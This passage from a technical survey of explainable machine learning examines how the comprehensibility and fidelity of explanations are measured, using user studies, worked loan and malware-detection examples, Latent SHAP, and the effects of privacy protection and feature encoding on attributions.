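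A quick test on a toy model would catch an error like this. Suppose the example had a fourth feature that the model ignores, and we scored one explanation that names this feature and another that names $x_1$ and $x_2$. Any score that rewards explanations for finding features whose removal matters must prefer $\{x_1, x_2\}$, but the formula in the audit gives the ignored feature a perfect 1.

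## How comprehensibility is measured

A computer can calculate fidelity scores by comparing an explanation with a model, but comprehensibility depends on the reader. The direct way to measure it is to give people explanations and see what they can do with them. *Unifying VXAI* describes such experiments as the gold standard. They are slow and expensive, so researchers often count the parts of the explanation instead.

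### Size

*Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor, 2019) lists the usual measures: the number of rules, the depth of a decision tree and the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. Each relies on a guess about how people read. Counting rules treats every rule as equally hard and assumes that the reader goes through all of them. Using depth assumes that the reader follows a single path. A tree of depth five can contain 31 questions. Someone who wants to know why one applicant was refused answers only five of them, but an auditor looking for unfair treatment may have to read them all. Counting weights assumes that every term takes the same effort to understand, so a feature named "income" counts the same as one named "V17".

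Islam and colleagues combine such counts into a single score:

$$E = \frac{w_1}{N_i} + \frac{w_2}{N_o} + w_3(1 - I)$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of pieces of information that go into the model, $N_o$ is the number in the explanation, and $I$ is the strength of the interactions between them, from 0 to 1. The three weights are equal by default. The justification for the formula is the psychologist George Miller's 1956 claim that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. But the formula doesn't fit that claim, because lengthening an explanation from one piece to two lowers the score by 0.17, while going from seven to 100 lowers it by only 0.04. Miller also counted in chunks, whose size depends on what the reader knows. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to some people and three to anyone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA.

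*What makes classification trees comprehensible* warns that reducing comprehensibility to complexity can produce models too simple to be either accurate or comprehensible. Format also matters. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, compared decision tables, binary trees, if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several features. People were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables, and found them the easiest to use. A full table for three yes/no conditions has eight rows, while a tree that settles some cases early may need only three questions, so counting parts could easily favour the tree, even though people did worse with trees. The result may not hold for every task, since the experiment was about credit scoring, and Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019),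 in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, cite a 1992 study in which users preferred trees to tables for games.

Lage and colleagues measured how different ways of making an explanation larger affect the reader. They wrote sets of rules about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and varied one or two aspects of the rules at a time. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task. Participants worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked one, or said whether changing one fact would change the answer. The table gives the estimated extra time per question for questions answered correctly.

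| Change to the explanation | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Defining concepts by name instead of writing them out in the rules | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. New concepts had a statistically significant effect for both food and medicine, length for only one of the two, and repetition for neither. So a measure that counts every part equally would miss the largest effect. The combined switch in the loan example, "low income together with missed payments", is such a concept. It counts as one term, but if these figures carried over, it would add as much reading time as five or six extra lines. They may not carry over, since most adults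 already understand the phrase, while the aliens' categories were new to every participant.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and removed those who failed the practice questions, so difficulty probably affected response time instead.

### Tests of what readers can do

A more direct test is whether the explanation helps people predict the model's output. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and predict the output for a changed version of that input. These tests are easy to design badly. For example, LIME displays the surrogate's predicted output, so anyone who sees a LIME explanation of the test input can usually read off the answer. People can also do well by guessing the true label whenever the model is accurate.

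Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests around these problems. They used two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, students predicted how the same changes to an input would affect the model's output, before and after seeing an explanation of the original output. Right and wrong model predictions were equally common, so students gained no advantage by guessing the correct label.

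Besides LIME, the study covered four kinds of explanation:

- Anchor gives a rule that nearly fixes the prediction when it applies.
- Prototype shows a similar known example. It comes from a model built for the purpose, so it is not strictly post-hoc.
- Decision Boundary lists edits that would flip the prediction.
- Composite combines all of these.

The table shows the change in accuracy over both tests, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. Before the explanations, accuracy averaged 63% on the reviews and 71% on the income records.

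| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on the income records had a clear effect. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, only Prototype had a clear effect, adding 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. With ten comparisons in each analysis, neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. The intervals are also wide, because the 2,166 responses came from only 39 test sessions, so the study could have missed useful effects. Some students had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time they needed it, a problem that *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tries to reduce by mixing the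 learning and test phases.

LIME used five features on both tasks, so the length of its explanations can't be why it seemed to help on only one. The difference might be due to fidelity. One review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the students had to predict whether changing three words would flip the output. LIME's explanation included those three words but gave each a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91. A student who understood the explanation perfectly would have predicted no change, but the output flipped. A simulation test therefore measures fidelity and comprehensibility together, and a researcher can't tell from a low score which one failed.

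One way to measure comprehensibility is to show people the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or a black box. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

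People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. This supports measuring comprehensibility by the number of features, at least when the task is to simulate the model. But participants followed the small transparent model no more closely than the large black box, although copying the model would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

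The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Surprisingly, in the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model's. It returned in the fourth, but was much smaller among people who received a warning about the unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted participants from the apartment. The presentation that best helped people predict the model's output did not help them notice its mistakes, so testing one ability can't replace testing the other.

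Researchers could also give these tests to language models, which would be far cheaper than recruiting people. But a language model would be a good substitute only if the same explanations improved both its predictions and people's. Matching people's answers would not be enough, because both people and models can get many questions right without any explanation. Also, in Lage and colleagues' experiments, harder explanations slowed people down without clearly making them less accurate, and language models have no obvious equivalent of this slowdown.

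### Ratings, and what readers wrongly infer

The easiest way to involve people is to ask them whether an explanation is clear. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On the film reviews, LIME received the highest average rating, 4.8, but improved students' accuracy in predicting the system's output by only one percentage point. Composite was among the best rated on both tasks and had no clear effect on accuracy in either. For the reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, which is consistent with at most a modest relationship.

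Lage and colleagues found a better match between ratings and speed, with participants rating explanations as harder to use when they took longer to answer. However, participants were paid per task, so they had a financial reason to dislike explanations that slowed them down.

People can also understand what an explanation states but infer more than it supports. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this by showing 200 people explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. The models were a decision tree and a logistic regression (a simple weighted formula). Because both are transparent, the explanations had perfect fidelity. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open, and could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

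For example, one explanation was a chart of how the prediction for one person changed with body mass index and glucose. Participants could use it to work out the effect of a higher glucose level. It did not show whether these two features were the most influential of the seven, but many participants inferred that they were. Another explanation ranked the features by overall importance, and participants wrongly took the ranking to show whether raising a feature would raise the risk.

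| Explanation | Correct on what it stated | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Ranking of features | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change that flips the output | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the coefficients of Xuan and colleagues' regression. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be correct 33% of the time, so for three of the four explanations, people did worse than chance on questions the explanation left open, because they drew definite conclusions it didn't support. For the ranking and the model itself, people who drew such conclusions were also more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

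Xuan and colleagues conclude that the more comprehensible explanations were also the more misleading. The table is consistent with this, but it covers only four explanations, each with its own questions. In the regression, only the smallest-change explanation differed significantly from the model itself on what was left open. There was also no significant link between the two kinds of score across individuals, so people who understood more of what was stated were neither more nor less prone to over-interpretation. The safer conclusion is that understanding an explanation well gives little protection against reading too much into it. Ease ratings do not indicate this risk either, since participants rated the chart and the ranking as easier to understand than the other two.

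### An automatic substitute: ClaDec

Some researchers try to measure comprehensibility automatically without counting parts. In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, Schneider and Vlachos (2022) explain a layer of an image classifier with a method called ClaDec. It trains a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the input image from the layer's activations (the vector of numbers that the layer computes for an input). Details that the classifier has discarded come out blurred or replaced by something more typical. For example, one reconstruction of a handbag kept its shape but lost its texture.

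Decoders blur pictures anyway, so Schneider and Vlachos train a reference network of the same design whose only task is to reproduce its input. If $X$ is the original picture, $\hat X_E$ ClaDec's reconstruction and $\hat X_R$ the reference's, the two scores are

$$\Delta \mathrm{Rec} = \mathrm{mean}\bigl(\lVert X - \hat X_E\rVert - \lVert X - \hat X_R\rVert\bigr), \qquad \Delta \mathrm{Acc} = \mathrm{Acc}(\hat X_E) - \mathrm{Acc}(\hat X_R)$$

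The first, distance from the original, is meant to measure comprehensibility. Schneider and Vlachos assume that people better understand pictures that resemble the familiar training data, so a smaller distance is better. To measure fidelity, they train a new classifier on each set of reconstructions and compare the classifiers' accuracies, reasoning that a faithful explanation of a good classifier should preserve what the task requires.

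An explanation that simply returned the input would be at distance zero from it, the best possible score. It would also be the same for a well-trained classifier, a broken one and one with random weights, so it would provide no information about the classifier. Schneider and Vlachos likewise say that such an explanation lacks fidelity, but their fidelity score, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the explanations, would not detect this. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, that accuracy is over 92% for the original pictures, 90.5% for ClaDec's reconstructions from the last layer of a VGG network, and 91.7% for the reference's reconstructions. The unchanged input would therefore score better than ClaDec on both measures. The method avoids this only by comparing reconstructions with each other and excluding the original as a candidate explanation.

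Two of the paper's other results point to the same weakness. Reconstructions from an untrained network, which classified at chance, were closer to the originals than those from the fully trained one, so they count as more comprehensible by this measure. A new classifier trained on the untrained network's reconstructions was still 85% accurate, because random weights preserve much of the picture. Accuracy is also measured against the true labels, so an explanation can score well if a classifier can learn the right answer from it, even where the explained network gets it wrong. Closeness to the input can indicate comprehensibility only if people can understand the input.

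### When the trade-off with fidelity is real

The claimed trade-off between fidelity and comprehensibility looks different when comprehensibility is measured by how well people perform tasks with an explanation rather than by the explanation's size. Suppose a careful reader is given one of three surrogates for the loan model and must use it to predict the lender's decision for each of the four copies in the LIME example. The lender approves scores of 600 or more.

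| Surrogate | Terms | Loss | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments only | 1 | 3,600 | 3 of 4 |
| Income and missed payments | 2 | 400 | 4 of 4 |
| "Low income together with missed payments" | 1 | 1,120 | 4 of 4 |

The second surrogate is less comprehensible than the first when measured by size, but more comprehensible when measured by simulation. For somebody who earns 50 thousand and has missed two payments, the first, shorter surrogate gives a score of 553, so the reader expects a refusal, but the model gives 620 and the lender approves. Simulation tests compare people's predictions with the model's output, so people tend to do better with a higher-fidelity surrogate as long as they can follow it. To that extent, the trade-off between fidelity and comprehensibility is an artefact of measuring comprehensibility by size.

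Fidelity and comprehensibility trade off when readers can't follow a detailed explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a model's eight weights, which described it exactly, but these people predicted its output less accurately than people who were shown a black box. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, extra detail slowed people down. A loan officer with a minute per case might reasonably accept a less exact explanation that a regulator would reject.

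Many explanations could also become clearer without losing any fidelity. The four explanations that Xuan and colleagues tested were all perfectly faithful, but people's accuracy on questions about what they stated ranged from 50% to 85%. Part of this gap arises because the explanations conveyed different information and so the questions differed, but the presentation of explanations could clearly be much better.

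Even where fidelity and comprehensibility trade off, the first gains in fidelity may reduce comprehensibility only slightly. ClaDec has a setting, $\alpha$, that shifts the decoder's training from resembling the input ($\alpha = 0$) to helping the explained classifier reach the right answer ($\alpha = 1$). On VGG, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9 increased the accuracy of the new classifier from 88.2% to 90.1%, while the distance from the original grew by only 11%. Raising it to 1 added another 0.2 points but made the distance 34 times as large, and people could no longer recognise the pictures. Giving even a little weight to resemblance brought back recognisable shapes.

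## Explaining models whose input features people cannot read

The experiments on comprehensibility mostly used features that participants already understood or could learn from a definition, such as the number of bathrooms in an apartment. But many models take inputs that have no everyday meaning, and a reader may learn nothing from an attribution over such inputs, even if it lists only a few features and gives each the correct score.

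### How features lose their meaning

Engineers transform data to make a model smaller or more accurate, and sometimes to hide confidential information. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original features with weighted sums of them, chosen so that the sums are uncorrelated and the first few capture most of the variation. Researchers often test fraud detectors on a public dataset of about 285,000 European card payments. Its publishers replaced all the features except time and amount with 28 such sums, labelled V1 to V28. The publishers kept the original features confidential, so an outsider can't say what V14 is made of. SHAP can still compute how much V14 contributed to a fraud score, and the result may be correct.

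Word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network learns to represent words, are another source of unreadable features, because no single number has to mean anything. If an engineer rotated all the lists in the same way and adjusted the next layer to undo the rotation, every output would stay the same, but the attributions to individual numbers would change.

Feature hashing is used when a list of names is too long to give each name its own column. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns any text into a random-looking number, assigns each name to one of a limited number of buckets. The model's input is only a number for each bucket.

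### What "bucket 417 matters" tells an analyst

Suppose a malware detector uses a hash to sort the names of imported functions into 1,024 buckets. With 100,000 different names, each bucket holds about 98 on average. If the explanation is "bucket 417 raised the score," a security analyst learns that the file imports at least one of about 98 functions, which probably have nothing in common except their hash.

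These bucket counts are realistic. Anderson and Roth (2018) released EMBER, a dataset of features from 1.1 million Windows programs, along with code that turns the features into model inputs. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes EMBER as a widely used benchmark and standard definition of features.

| What EMBER's code hashes | Buckets |
|---|---|
| Imported functions, each with the name of its library | 1,024 |
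| Imported libraries | 256 |
| Exported functions | 128 |
| Size, virtual size and entropy of the file's sections | 50 each |
| Text fields in the file's header | 10 each |

The first three rows account for 1,408 of the 2,351 features that the model receives, or 60%.

An analyst who has the original file can narrow down the 98 candidates. EMBER includes the readable lists of functions as well as the code, so the analyst can hash each function in the file and see which one falls into bucket 417. One of EMBER's sample files imports 41 functions. The chance that any given function shares its bucket with one of the other 40 is only about 4%, so the analyst will usually find a single name.

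But that name may not be why the model reacts to the bucket. `WriteProcessMemory`, a function that malware uses to tamper with other programs, could share a bucket with a harmless graphics function. If the model learned from malware that this bucket is suspicious, a game that imports the graphics function would also get a higher score. An explanation that names the graphics function would be faithful, but it would baffle readers. They would find `WriteProcessMemory` more plausible, but that explanation would be false because the game doesn't import it.

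Removal rules that use averages also work poorly with hashed features. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MALMIXER*, point out that the average of two hash values is meaningless. Averaging the contents of a bucket makes more sense, but the result is still an off-distribution input, because a program cannot import 0.3 of a function.

### A short, exact explanation that misleads

A transformation can cause problems even if, unlike hashing, it discards no information. Suppose a lender's model is $f = 2x_1$, where $x_1$ is income, and does not use debt, $x_2$. Both features are measured in standard deviations from the mean, and the reference is the average applicant, $(0, 0)$. The score to explain is that of an applicant at $(1, -1)$, who has above-average income and below-average debt and scores 2.

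An engineer now runs PCA. For any two standardised features that are correlated, the components are

$$z_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and the same model becomes $f = \sqrt{2}\,z_1 + \sqrt{2}\,z_2$. The applicant has $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = \sqrt{2}$, so $z_1$ contributes 0 and $z_2$ contributes 2. An explanation that mentions only $z_2$ is as short as possible and accounts for the whole score.

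To make this readable, the engineer looks up what $z_2$ is made of and translates its contribution back into income and debt.

| Contribution | From income | From debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{2}\,z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| $\sqrt{2}\,z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both components | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the engineer keeps only $z_2$, income and debt each get 1, and the applicant may wrongly conclude that paying off more debt would raise the score, even though the model never uses debt. Only translating both components gives the right answer, 2 for income and 0 for debt. The two parts of the first component cancel to a total of zero, so dropping it looks harmless, but this removes the correction for debt.

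The same holds for any linear model $f = w \cdot x$ and any rotation $z = Rx$. The contribution of the original feature $j$ is

$$w_j x_j = \sum_i (Rw)_i\,R_{ij}\,x_j$$

where the sum runs over all the components, including those whose own contributions are zero.

Fidelity scores reveal the mistake only if the evaluator removes income or debt rather than components. When the evaluator removes components, the attribution of 0 to $z_1$ and 2 to $z_2$ predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is 0. When the evaluator removes income or debt one at a time, the translated attribution (1, 1) is off by 1 each time, so its infidelity is 1. Evaluators who report a fidelity score for a translated explanation therefore need to state which features they removed.

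In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) count principal components as unreadable unless they come with a description of the features they were computed from. The loan example shows that such a description is not enough, because the explanation misled the applicant even though the engineer knew exactly what $z_2$ was made of.

### Two directions of translation

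A safer approach is to choose readable features first, alter them, and convert the altered inputs into the model's features, rather than translate attributions after computing them. LIME does this with its interpretable representation. For a text, LIME deletes words and the classifier computes the embeddings of the rest, so nobody has to interpret an embedding.

To explain a model in terms of readable features, LIME needs a map from those features to the model's inputs. *Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) describes the requirement as an invertible transformation, but LIME never has to map inputs back to readable features. It can therefore work with hashed inputs. Although a bucket number alone is not enough to recover a function's name, we can delete a name from a file's list, hash the list again and run the detector.

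| Model's inputs | Readable features | Readable → model | Model → readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components with known weights | Original columns | Yes | Yes, if all components are kept |
| V1 to V28 in the card data | Original columns | No, outsiders lack the weights | No |
| Hash buckets | Function names | Yes, by hashing | Only with the file's list of names |
| Word embeddings | Words | Yes, by looking them up | Usually, by finding the nearest word |
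| Pixels | "Smiling", "wearing earrings" | No single correct picture | Yes, with errors, using a classifier |

Bitton and colleagues want to solve the case in the last row. A classifier can detect whether the person in a photograph is smiling, but "the same person, not smiling" describes countless photographs, and LIME would have to select one to use as input to the model.

### Latent SHAP: working with a one-way map

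Latent SHAP needs only the last column of the table, a map $h$ from the model's inputs to readable features. It guesses the model's output for a readable description by looking at inputs with similar descriptions. The method has eight steps:

1. Sample a background set of ordinary inputs.
2. Translate them into readable features with $h$.
3. Mix values from the explained input into the background examples, once in the model's features and once in the readable ones.
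4. Run the model on the mixtures of model features, and translate those mixtures with $h$. This gives a library of readable descriptions with known outputs.
5. Measure how close each readable mixture is to each description in the library.
6. Estimate the output for each readable mixture as a weighted average of the known outputs, with more weight on closer descriptions.
7. Average these estimates for each set of readable features taken from the explained input.
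8. Fit SHAP's weighted linear model to the averages.

The sixth step replaces the missing map. For a readable mixture $z'$ and library entries $x_i$, it computes

$$\hat f(z') = \sum_i \frac{e^{\pi(h(x_i),\,z')}}{\sum_k e^{\pi(h(x_k),\,z')}}\; f(x_i)$$

where $\pi$ is the closeness of two descriptions. Bitton and colleagues state the assumption behind it, which is that the readable features and the model's inputs are statistically related. In practice, the relation has to be strong enough for inputs with similar descriptions to get similar outputs. When the model relies on something the descriptions leave out, such as the lighting of a photograph, readable features that tend to occur with good lighting will get the credit.

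Bitton and colleagues tested Latent SHAP on a problem where they could compute reference explanations. They trained a simple classifier to tell whether the sum of four features exceeded the sum of four others, and it was 98.2% accurate. They used PCA as the translation into readable features. Principal components are usually hard to read, but PCA has an exact inverse, which ordinary SHAP could use to produce the reference explanations. With 200 background examples, Latent SHAP's explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the reference, where 1 means that two explanations point in the same direction. With small amounts of noise in the translation and more than 100 background examples, the average was between 0.78 and 0.9.

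These similarities suggest closer agreement than there is. When two explanations are scaled to the same length, a cosine of 0.93 means that the difference between them is 37% as long as either explanation, and a cosine of 0.78 means 66%. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so the test could not detect whether the method's attributions are too small, and they may be. If closeness ranges from 0 to 1, as in the paper's definition, the formula gives the closest library entry at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as much weight as the farthest. The estimates would then fall near the overall average, which would shrink the attributions.

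They also compared Latent SHAP with a naive method that computes SHAP values for the model's inputs and then applies the transformation to those values. The naive method did very poorly, and the loan example shows why. The SHAP values for income and debt are (2, 0). Rotating them gives about (1.41, 1.41) for the two components, but the correct values are (0, 2). An attribution combines the model's weights with the applicant's values, so it can't be transformed in the same way as an input.

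The second test used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes/no labels. Bitton and colleagues trained one network to predict whether a face would be labelled attractive, and a second to translate photographs into the other 39 labels. The translator's F1 score, which accounts for both missed labels and false alarms, was 82.7%. The explanations used labels such as heavy makeup, which are much easier to understand than coloured pixels. There were no reference explanations to compare them with, so Bitton and colleagues compared the attributions with the correlations between each label and attractiveness in the data, and found that they agreed. This is weak evidence of fidelity, because a method that picked up correlations in the data instead of what the model relied on would also pass. The explanations also depended on the size of the background set. For one photograph,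 "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important feature with 50 background examples but was no longer in the top nine with 150.

### Fidelity when the translation has errors

Suppose an explanation $g$ predicts the model's output from the translated features $h(x)$. A standard identity from statistics splits its average squared error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - g(h(x)))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid h(x))\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid h(x)] - g(h(x)))^2\bigr]$$

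The mismatch between a model and an explanation in readable features has two parts. The first is how much the model's output varies among inputs with the same readable description, which no explanation in those features can reduce. The second is the error that the explanation itself adds.

For example, suppose a model outputs 1 for people who are smiling and 0 for everyone else, half the people in the photographs are smiling, and the translator mislabels 10% of each group. The model's average output is then 0.9 for photographs labelled "smiling" and 0.1 for the rest. In the best possible explanation based on these labels, smiling adds 0.8 to the output, when the true effect is 1, and the average squared error is 0.09. All of this error comes from the translator, though a researcher who saw only the error might blame the explanation method. If the translator recognised open mouths more reliably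 than smiles, the explanation would probably also attribute some of the effect to open mouths, although the model ignores them.

The explanation is accurate if "smiling" means "labeled as smiling by the translator", but readers will take the word in its ordinary sense. Reports should therefore give the translator's error rate alongside the fidelity score.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating a LIME explanation's fidelity on the altered copies and showing the user the estimate. This helps, but the copies differ from the original only in ways that the readable features can express. For the model that labels sepia photographs "retro", no copy changes the tone of the patches that remain visible, so the surrogate could fit all the copies well without revealing that the label depends on tone.

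### Designing features for readers

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by choosing features with readers in mind. For *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked for a year with child-welfare staff in Colorado who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The staff had a risk score from 1 to 20, based on a linear model that used 461 features to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The Sibyl tool explained the scores in several ways, including a list of SHAP contributions.

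In the main study, 13 screeners made 73 case analyses. They marked the list of contributions as helpful in 91.8% of the analyses, compared with 16.4% for a page where they could change a feature and see the new score. They never marked the page on the model's overall feature importance as helpful. The results for 12 non-experts were similar. These figures are ratings, and the experiments on film reviews showed that ratings can be high for explanations that barely improve people's predictions. The factor data were synthetic, and the study did not measure whether the screeners made better decisions.

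The screeners' comments are more informative about features. SHAP values are easy to compute for a linear model, so low fidelity was probably not the main source of confusion. Screeners objected to the length of the list, and the final version shows ten factors unless the user asks for more. They disliked "child has siblings: False", so the tool now says "child does not have siblings". One screener could not imagine why missing dates of birth for two parents would lower a child's risk.

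Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues later wrote that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features. The screeners' written reasons for distrusting a score only partly support this. Of the 12 reasons in the Sibyl paper's table, three were that the model had overlooked a key factor and two that it weighted factors wrongly, but three were simply that the score seemed wrong. Two concerned confusing information. The example in the paper is a mismatch between the tool and the case description, which could have arisen because the study combined real descriptions with synthetic data.

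Their taxonomy draws on this project and four others, and it separates several properties that people lump together as "interpretable":

| Property | Meaning | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words or codes the reader knows | `x12` |
| Human-worded | Phrased as the reader would phrase it | "Gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | Refers to a real quantity the reader can reason about | The logarithm of humidity |
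| Meaningful | The reader sees why it relates to the outcome | Parents' missing dates of birth |
| Trackable | Linked to the raw data behind it | A filled-in value that looks like a measurement |
| Simulatable | The reader could recompute it | "Test grade over time", with no formula |

An EMBER bucket is unreadable but trackable for anyone who has the file's list of functions. V14 is neither readable nor trackable for an outsider. Researchers rarely make such distinctions. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 offered even a brief definition or measure, and only one measured interpretability directly with a user study.

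They recommend undoing some transformations before showing an explanation, such as by converting standardised values back to ordinary units or displaying a patient's pulse signal beside its average. These changes do not reduce fidelity, since the model's attributions stay the same. Removing features that users find meaningless is riskier. If the child-welfare model lowers its score when dates of birth are missing, a supervisor needs to know that, just as users of the atheism classifier needed to see that it relied on "Posting".

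Readers can also infer too much from a readable feature name. *Semantic Data Representation for Explainable Windows Malware Detection Models* (2024) builds a structured vocabulary of readable concepts from EMBER's data and warns that a program may import a function without ever calling it. An analyst who reads "imports `WriteProcessMemory`" should not conclude that the program tampers with other programs.

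### What privacy protection does to explanations

Privacy methods can change an explanation even when every feature keeps its name. Differentially private training limits each training record's influence and adds noise, so that nobody can reliably tell from the model whether a given person's record was used. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for failure, so a smaller value of the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ means more privacy.

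Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, trained three kinds of image network to recognise pneumonia and tuberculosis in chest X-rays, with and without this protection, at six values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.4 to 10. They compared the explanations of the private and ordinary versions for images on which both made the same prediction. For two of the five explanation methods, the explanations differed on whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction for more than 45% of pixels, close to the 50% expected by chance. For the other three, the average correlation between the two versions' rankings of the pixels that counted in favour never exceeded 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Yet the private models were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones in almost all cases.

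Manna and Sett's evidence supports the claim that a private model's explanations are a poor substitute for those of the ordinary model. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that common explanation methods don't work with private models. Two networks can reach the same diagnosis in different ways, and faithful explanations should then differ. In almost every layer, Manna and Sett found no detectable relationship between the two models' sensitivities, which suggests that the models work differently. A hospital that uses the private model needs explanations that match that model.

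*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* measures how closely explanations match the models they describe. It applies three privacy methods to four tabular data sets: synthetic training data, differentially private training, and noise added to finished explanations. Fidelity scores mostly stayed close to their original values, but the models' accuracy, which those scores don't measure, often fell. On credit-card default data, differentially private training reduced accuracy from 75% to 69% at the weakest privacy setting and to 38% at the strongest.

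Manna and Sett also report mixed results from earlier work on tabular data. One study found that moderate masking of the training data had little effect on Shapley values. Another found that k-anonymity, which makes each record indistinguishable from at least $k-1$ others, worsened explanations of how an input would have to change to get a different result.

Adding noise to finished explanations does not change the model or its accuracy, so any loss of fidelity comes from the noise. Manna and Sett averaged each X-ray heat map over blocks of 14 by 14 pixels before adding noise, so the protected map also uses coarser features than the original. The average structural similarity between the protected and original maps, where 1 means identical, was between 0.43 and 0.56 depending on the method and diagnosis. They report that physicians still found some of the protected maps useful when $\varepsilon$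 was 4 or more.

On the tabular data, added noise reduced the success of attacks that infer a person's sex, race or age group from an explanation by up to 49%, often to little better than guessing. Surprisingly, the same noise left most fidelity scores almost unchanged. The explanations may have kept the information that matters for fidelity, or the scores may be too insensitive to reflect the damage. Scoring completely random attributions with the same metrics would help distinguish these possibilities, because a metric that rates them about as highly as the real ones can't show that the noisy explanations are still faithful.

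## How encoding and grouping features changes the explanation

Even a feature that everyone understands can receive very different attributions depending on how it is encoded. Age, for example, can be a number of years, a bracket such as "under 50", or a set of yes/no columns, one for each bracket. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, illustrate the problem with four loan applicants aged 30, 40, 40 and 50.

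Suppose the score is age divided by 100. The four applicants serve as the background, so the average score is 0.40. The 30-year-old scores 0.30, and since age is the only feature, its attribution is the whole difference, −0.10. An analyst then puts everyone under 50 in one bracket and represents the bracket by its median age, 40. The model stays the same, but it receives the ages 40, 40, 40 and 50, so the average score becomes 0.425. The 30-year-old's age is now entered as 40, which gives a score of 0.40. The attribution of age is therefore 0.40 − 0.425 = −0.025, a quarter of what it was.

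### Whether each coding asks a different question

A defender of SHAP could reply that neither number is wrong, because −0.10 measures the effect of being 30 and −0.025 measures the effect of being under 50.

These are different questions, but −0.025 is the wrong answer to the second one. The background applicants under 50 have an average score of 0.367, because one of them is 30. Learning that an applicant is under 50 therefore lowers the expected score from 0.40 to 0.367, a change of −0.033. Learning that the applicant is exactly 30 lowers it by another 0.067, for a total change of −0.10. The figure of −0.025 is correct only for a 40-year-old in a population where nobody is younger than 40.

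The recoded explanation starts from an average of 0.425 and subtracts 0.025 to give 0.40, but the applicant's score is 0.30. SHAP's guarantee that the attributions add up to the output still holds, but for the recoded input instead of the real one.

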